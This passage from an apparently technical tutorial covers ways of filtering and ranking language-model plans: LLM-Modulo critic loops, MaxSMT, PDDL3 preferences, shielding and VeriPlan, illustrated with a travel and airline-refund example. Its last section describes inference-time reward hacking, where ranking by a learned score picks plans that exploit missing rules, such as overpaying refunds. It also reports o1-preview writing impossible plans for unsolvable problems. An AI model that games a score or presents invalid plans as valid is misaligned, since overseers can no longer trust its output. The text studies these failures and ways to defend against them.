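B is the best trip within the budget. If the system instead subtracts $w$ points for every €100 spent, B beats A only if $w$ is below 1 and beats C only if $w$ is above 1.67, so B never wins. *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on compressing models, notes that weighted sums can miss good trade-offs in this way, especially when the options are discrete, as they are in a list of plans. Subtracting points only for spending above €1,000 would let B win at any $w$ above 1.67, but the designer would have to know about trip C to set that weight.

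Fitting weights to data can also make them drift. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a robot arm whose controller proposes up to 75 short movement sequences at a time. A simulator predicts what each would do, and the system picks the one with the best weighted sum of safety and progress. The researchers added errors to the simulator, then fitted new weights to compensate. When the error was noise in object positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero, which removed safety from the score. The fitting target counted safety and progress equally, so the noisy safety predictions were presumably too unreliable to help. Violations rose from 51 to 55 in 600 episodes, which could be chance.

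### LLM-Modulo

The best-known design that pairs a language model with exact checkers is LLM-Modulo, from Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. The name alludes to satisfiability modulo theories. It works as a loop:

1. The language model drafts a plan from the request, which it may first have helped the user to complete.
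2. Reformulators, often language models too, translate the draft into the format each critic needs.
3. Hard critics check correctness. The plan validator VAL can do this for PDDL problems, and other critics check timing or resources, run unit tests or use a simulator.
4. Soft critics comment on style and on the user's preferences. A language model may play this part.
5. A controller merges the comments into one prompt, and the model drafts again.

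For the trip from Lisbon to Rome and Vienna, the model might first propose flying on Wednesday. The budget critic reports that the €1,080 total exceeds the €1,000 limit, and a style critic flags three churches in one afternoon. In the next draft, the model moves the flight to Tuesday and removes a church.

A plan counts as valid once all the hard critics accept it, so the loop is sound if the critics are. It isn't complete, because the language model may never propose a valid plan. Kambhampati and colleagues accept this in exchange for flexibility, because critics are easier to combine than solvers and a language model can draft plans for problems that a planner's input language can't express. People stay out of the inner loop. An expert approves the model of the world once per domain, and the user settles the specification once per problem.

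As described, LLM-Modulo stops once it finds an acceptable plan rather than comparing several to find the best, so the soft critics affect the result only through their feedback. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applies the method to travel planning and runs the loop until every critic agrees or ten rounds have passed, which makes the soft critics act as hard ones.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the loop on four scheduling tasks, with up to ten rounds. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested it with OpenAI's first reasoning models on harder problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

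| Task | Model | Alone | With critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning (180 requests) | GPT-4o | 8.3 | 23.9 |
| Trip planning (1,600) | GPT-4o | 3.4 | 40.0 |
| Meeting planning (1,000) | GPT-4o | 49.1 | 59.8 |
| Calendar scheduling (1,000) | GPT-4o | 56.1 | 83.3 |
| Block stacking, 20 or more steps (110) | o1-preview | 23.6 | 98.2 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle (55) | o1-preview | 12.7 | 43.6 |
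| Trip planning, ten cities (200) | o1-preview | 4.0 | 15.5 |

In the four GPT-4o rows, the critics came from the benchmarks' own scoring code, so the gains show what a loop can achieve when the right checks already exist. In other settings, writing those checks is the hard part. Critics also can't help much when the model can't produce a reasonable first plan. In earlier tests that Kambhampati and colleagues report, feedback from VAL raised success on block stacking to 82%, but only to about 10% when misleading names replaced the ordinary ones.

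Meeting planning has one of the smallest gains, plausibly because the task is to meet as many friends as possible, but the critic checks only that each meeting is feasible. A plan that meets three friends when five were possible passes, and the loop ends. Ranking plans by the number of friends met would address this, provided the system kept drafting after the first plan passed.

GPT-4o-mini did consistently worse on calendar scheduling when the feedback was only that its answer was wrong, but giving it the first error worked about as well as giving it all of them. On travel planning, deleting options that a critic had already ruled out, such as a flat with a seven-night minimum for a five-night stay, raised GPT-4o's score from 21.1% to 36.1%. The largest improvement came from asking GPT-4o-mini for several solutions in each round, which raised its calendar scheduling score from 61.6% to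 87.4%.

The title's claim that language models can't plan is out of date for newer models, as the competition results of Corrêa and colleagues show. But that study counted any valid plan as a success. Classical planners are still much better at finding the shortest plan, so a ranking step may be useful even when a model reliably produces acceptable plans.

### How many candidates to draw

If each candidate passes the gate with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $N$ fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. With $p = 0.3$ and eight candidates, that is $0.7^8 \approx 0.058$. On average, 2.4 candidates pass. In about one case in five, exactly one passes, so there is nothing to rank.

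The formula assumes that every task has the same $p$. Suppose half of an airline's requests are easy, with 58% of candidates passing, and half are hard, with 2% passing. The average is still 30%, but all eight candidates fail 43% of the time, almost always on the hard requests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* On each individual maths problem, the chance of every attempt failing drops exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over a whole benchmark, it drops much more slowly, because a few problems with tiny success rates account for most of the remaining failures. An airline therefore can't work out how many candidates it needs from an overall pass rate of 30%. For the hard requests, giving the model a counterexample is likely to help more than generating another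 eight drafts.

Checking plans before ranking them selects the same plan as ranking them first, provided the system works down the ranked list until a plan passes, but the two orders need different numbers of checks and scorings. With eight candidates and a 30% pass rate, checking first takes eight checks and an average of 2.4 scorings, while ranking first takes eight scorings and an average of about 3.1 checks if a plan's score is unrelated to whether it passes.

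| Time per check | Time per scoring | Check first | Rank first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 seconds | 32 seconds | 83 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 1 second | 482 seconds | 196 seconds |

Exact checks on short plans are usually faster than a learned judge, so they normally run first. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "hybrid verifier" for a system that runs tests and then uses a learned judge to assess style, explanation or safety.

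In this example, checking only the top-ranked plan succeeds 30% of the time, compared with 94% for checking all eight. The top-ranked plan is even less likely to pass if the score rewards brevity, because skipping a required check makes a plan shorter.

### Solvers that optimise

A solver can search all the plans its formula describes, while sampling finds only the best of those the model proposed. In a MaxSMT problem, the engineer marks some constraints as hard and gives each of the others, called soft constraints, a weight. The solver satisfies all the hard constraints while minimizing the total weight of the broken soft ones.

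The same trip could have a hard limit of €1,100 and three soft preferences: at least two nights in Rome (weight 3), at least two nights in Vienna (weight 2) and a total cost of at most €1,000 (weight 2).

| Flight to Vienna | Nights in Rome, Vienna | Total | Broken preferences | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 1, 3 | €970 | Rome | 3 |
| Wednesday | 2, 2 | €1,080 | price | 2 |
| Thursday | 3, 1 | €1,010 | Vienna, price | 4 |

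One simple method is to find any solution and then repeatedly require a better one. Suppose the solver first returns Thursday, with a penalty of 4. The system adds the constraint "penalty below 4" and gets Tuesday, with a penalty of 3. It adds "below 3" and gets Wednesday, with a penalty of 2. With "below 2" the formula is unsatisfiable, which proves that no trip has a lower penalty than Wednesday's.

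The score is still a weighted sum, but it covers only things the traveller is willing to trade off. A plan must stay within the €1,100 limit, however many preferences that breaks.

PDDL3 offers something similar for planners. A designer can label a goal or a rule about the whole run as a preference, and a metric then charges for each one that the plan breaks. For the airline, part of a problem file might read:

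```
(:constraints
  (sometime-before (cancelled b1) (checked b1)))
(:goal (and (cancelled b1)
  (preference card (refunded-to-card b1))
  (preference offer (offered-new-flight b1))))
(:metric minimize (+ (* 5 (is-violated card))
                     (* 2 (is-violated offer))))
```

The check for flown flights has no label, so it is a hard constraint. A planner that can't satisfy both preferences should drop the offer of a new flight before it drops the refund to the card.

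Many planners don't support this part of the language, but a designer can convert each preference about the final state into an ordinary goal. The planner can meet that goal either with a zero-cost action that requires the preference to be true, or with an action that gives up on the preference at a cost equal to its weight. Any planner that minimises total cost can then handle the problem.

Both methods need preferences written as formulas. "A charming hotel" isn't a formula, but a language model could rate every hotel for charm and the solver could use the ratings as weights. The solver would then search every combination of hotels for the highest total rating, including combinations that contain wrongly rated hotels.

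### Shielding

An agent that chooses its actions one at a time can rank its possible next actions instead of whole plans. Shielding is a technique from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error a policy for choosing actions. Before each step, a shield computed from a model of the world removes the unsafe actions, and the learned policy selects the highest-ranked action from the rest.

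An action is safe if the agent can still follow the rules afterwards, whatever happens. The shield finds safe actions by working backwards. Suppose a passenger whose trip is cancelled must get a refund, refunds need a manager's approval, and the agent may not stop while a passenger is owed money.

1. The state "cancelled, approval refused" breaks the rule, so the shield marks it as unsafe.
2. From "cancelled, manager not yet asked", the only way forward is to ask, and the manager may refuse. That state is unsafe too.
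3. From "booking active, manager not yet asked", cancelling leads to an unsafe state, but asking doesn't, because the booking is still active if the manager refuses. The state is safe, and the shield removes only the action of cancelling.

Another pass changes nothing, so the calculation stops. The policy may now look up the fare, write to the passenger or ask the manager in any order, but it can cancel only after approval. Agent-C's more permissive check would have allowed the early cancellation.

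How much the shield blocks depends on its model of the world. If the model allows the payment system to fail forever, no state with a cancelled booking is safe, so the shield blocks every cancellation. The calculation also has to cover every state in advance, so it has the same state explosion problem as a model checker.

### Letting users decide how strict a rule is

In all these methods, somebody has to decide which rules are hard. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) gives that decision to the user. It extracts rules from a request, translates them into temporal logic and back into English, and asks the user to confirm them. Each confirmed rule gets a slider from 0% to 100%. The PRISM model checker tests the language model's plan, the language model revises it up to twice, and the user can then move the sliders and run the process again.

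In VeriPlan, a plan that breaks a fully strict rule fails, while breaking a softer rule only produces a notice. The system draws a weighted sample of the rules for the model checker, so softer rules are less likely to be checked. Setting a rule's slider to 50% therefore doesn't make it half as important as the other rules, and VeriPlan doesn't look for the plan that best respects the soft rules.

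Twelve people tried it on problems such as scheduling a week or cooking several dishes at once. Each used the full system and three versions with parts removed. They rated the full system more useful than the version without sliders ($p = 0.047$), but their ratings of performance, ease and satisfaction didn't differ significantly. This is weak evidence for the sliders, because only one of the four results was significant, and only just. Removing the step in which users confirm the rules made a clearer difference. The study measured people's impressions, not whether the plans were right.

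Interviewees seemed to interpret the sliders in different ways. Seven valued them for tasks like scheduling, where priorities shift. Six used them for emphasis, raising the strictness of rules that the model kept breaking. Four couldn't tell what a given percentage would do.

One of the paper's examples shows that people who can soften rules may give one up unnecessarily when the language model fails. A counsellor must escort three family members to another room, one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone together. After the model fails several times, the user moves a slider to relax one rule to 50%, hoping the counsellor can take two people at once. But the puzzle can be solved with every rule intact if the counsellor brings one person back partway through. A solver could have found this solution before the user relaxed the rule, and if there had been no solution, it could have proved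 that.

### When the best-scoring plan exploits a gap

Filtering plans and then ranking them has a weakness that neither step has alone. If the gate lacks a rule, it admits plans that exploit the gap, and the score may rank those plans highest.

Rules 1 and 2 at the airline don't limit the size of a refund. Suppose 30% of candidate plans pass the gate, and these include the 1% of all candidates that pay the passenger too much. The ranking score is a learned prediction of passenger satisfaction, so an overpaying plan beats every honest one. If the airline simply took the first plan to pass, it would overpay in one case in 30. With ranking, the result depends on the number of candidates:

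| Candidates | Chance that none passes | Chance that an overpaying plan wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1% |
| 8 | 6% | 8% |
| 30 | 0.002% | 26% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 63% |

Selecting for high scores picks out the rare bad plan in this example, even though nobody is trying to cheat. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

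How much an imperfect score harms selection depends on the kind of error in it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) analyzes a mild case, in which the score and the true quality are both normally distributed with correlation $\rho$. Choosing the highest-scoring of $N$ candidates then delivers a fraction $\rho$ of the gain that a perfect score would, so adding candidates always helps, but more slowly. Quality falls as candidates are added when the errors are concentrated among the top scores, as with the overpaying plans.

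In their experiments on small program-writing tasks, a learned scorer that looked only at surface features chose better programs as the number of candidates rose to about 512. By 2,048 candidates, its choices passed only 10% of the test cases, against 83% for selection by running the programs. In a larger set of tasks, the scorer's choices levelled off instead, and at 4,096 candidates they did about a third as well as those of exact selection. A language model told to write answers that would fool a judge failed to do so, but selecting the answers the judge scored highest from a set of honest ones still produced large gaps between the judge's score and the truth.

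Khattar and colleagues tested a filter that kept only the robot movements a simulator predicted to be safe, then chose the remaining movement that made the most progress. When the simulator had noisy object positions, the number of decisions that led to an unsafe movement rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. No filter based on the same predictions could have removed these movements. Part of the increase may be because the system moved more often. With five candidates, nothing passed the filter in 268 decisions and the system did nothing, while with 75 at least one movement always passed.

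Drawing more candidates still helped on average in their main test, which used the weighted sum. Across 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error, going from one candidate to 75 cut the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect simulator, the share fell to 4.5%. Results with the imperfect simulators got much worse on a few tasks, but the researchers selected those tasks after seeing the results, and each had ten runs per setting.

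The obvious response is to limit how strongly the system selects for high scores. In the table above, the airline has reason to stop at about eight candidates, because going to 30 removes a 6% chance of finding no plan but adds 18 percentage points to the chance of overpaying. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under common conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for that point, but it needs examples whose true quality is known. A softer limit is to choose among the candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores. Khattar and colleagues found that this reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% for one kind of simulator error, but it did much less when object positions were noisy.

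People can also review some of the selected plans, especially those that pass narrowly, such as a cancellation 23 hours and 58 minutes after booking, and those that score far above the rest, because exploits often score well. Reddy M and Karmakar found that when they ran selected programs and trained the scorer on the results, each result was worth about ten times as much as one from a randomly chosen program. This supports focusing the airline's reviews on selected plans. When a reviewer finds an overpayment, a new hard constraint that no refund may exceed the fare will block such plans regardless of their score.

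The last response is to refuse when no plan passes. The language model can't be relied on to do this itself. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 block-stacking problems that have no solution. It recognised 27 of them as unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a complete, impossible plan for the other 54. Newer models may do better, but a gate refuses whether or not the model recognises that a problem is unsolvable. Refusing does little harm at an airline, where the booking stays as it was and a member of staff takes over. It may do more harm when a robot arm has stopped with a full cup above somebody's hand, and Khattar and colleagues didn't test whether stopping would have been safe.
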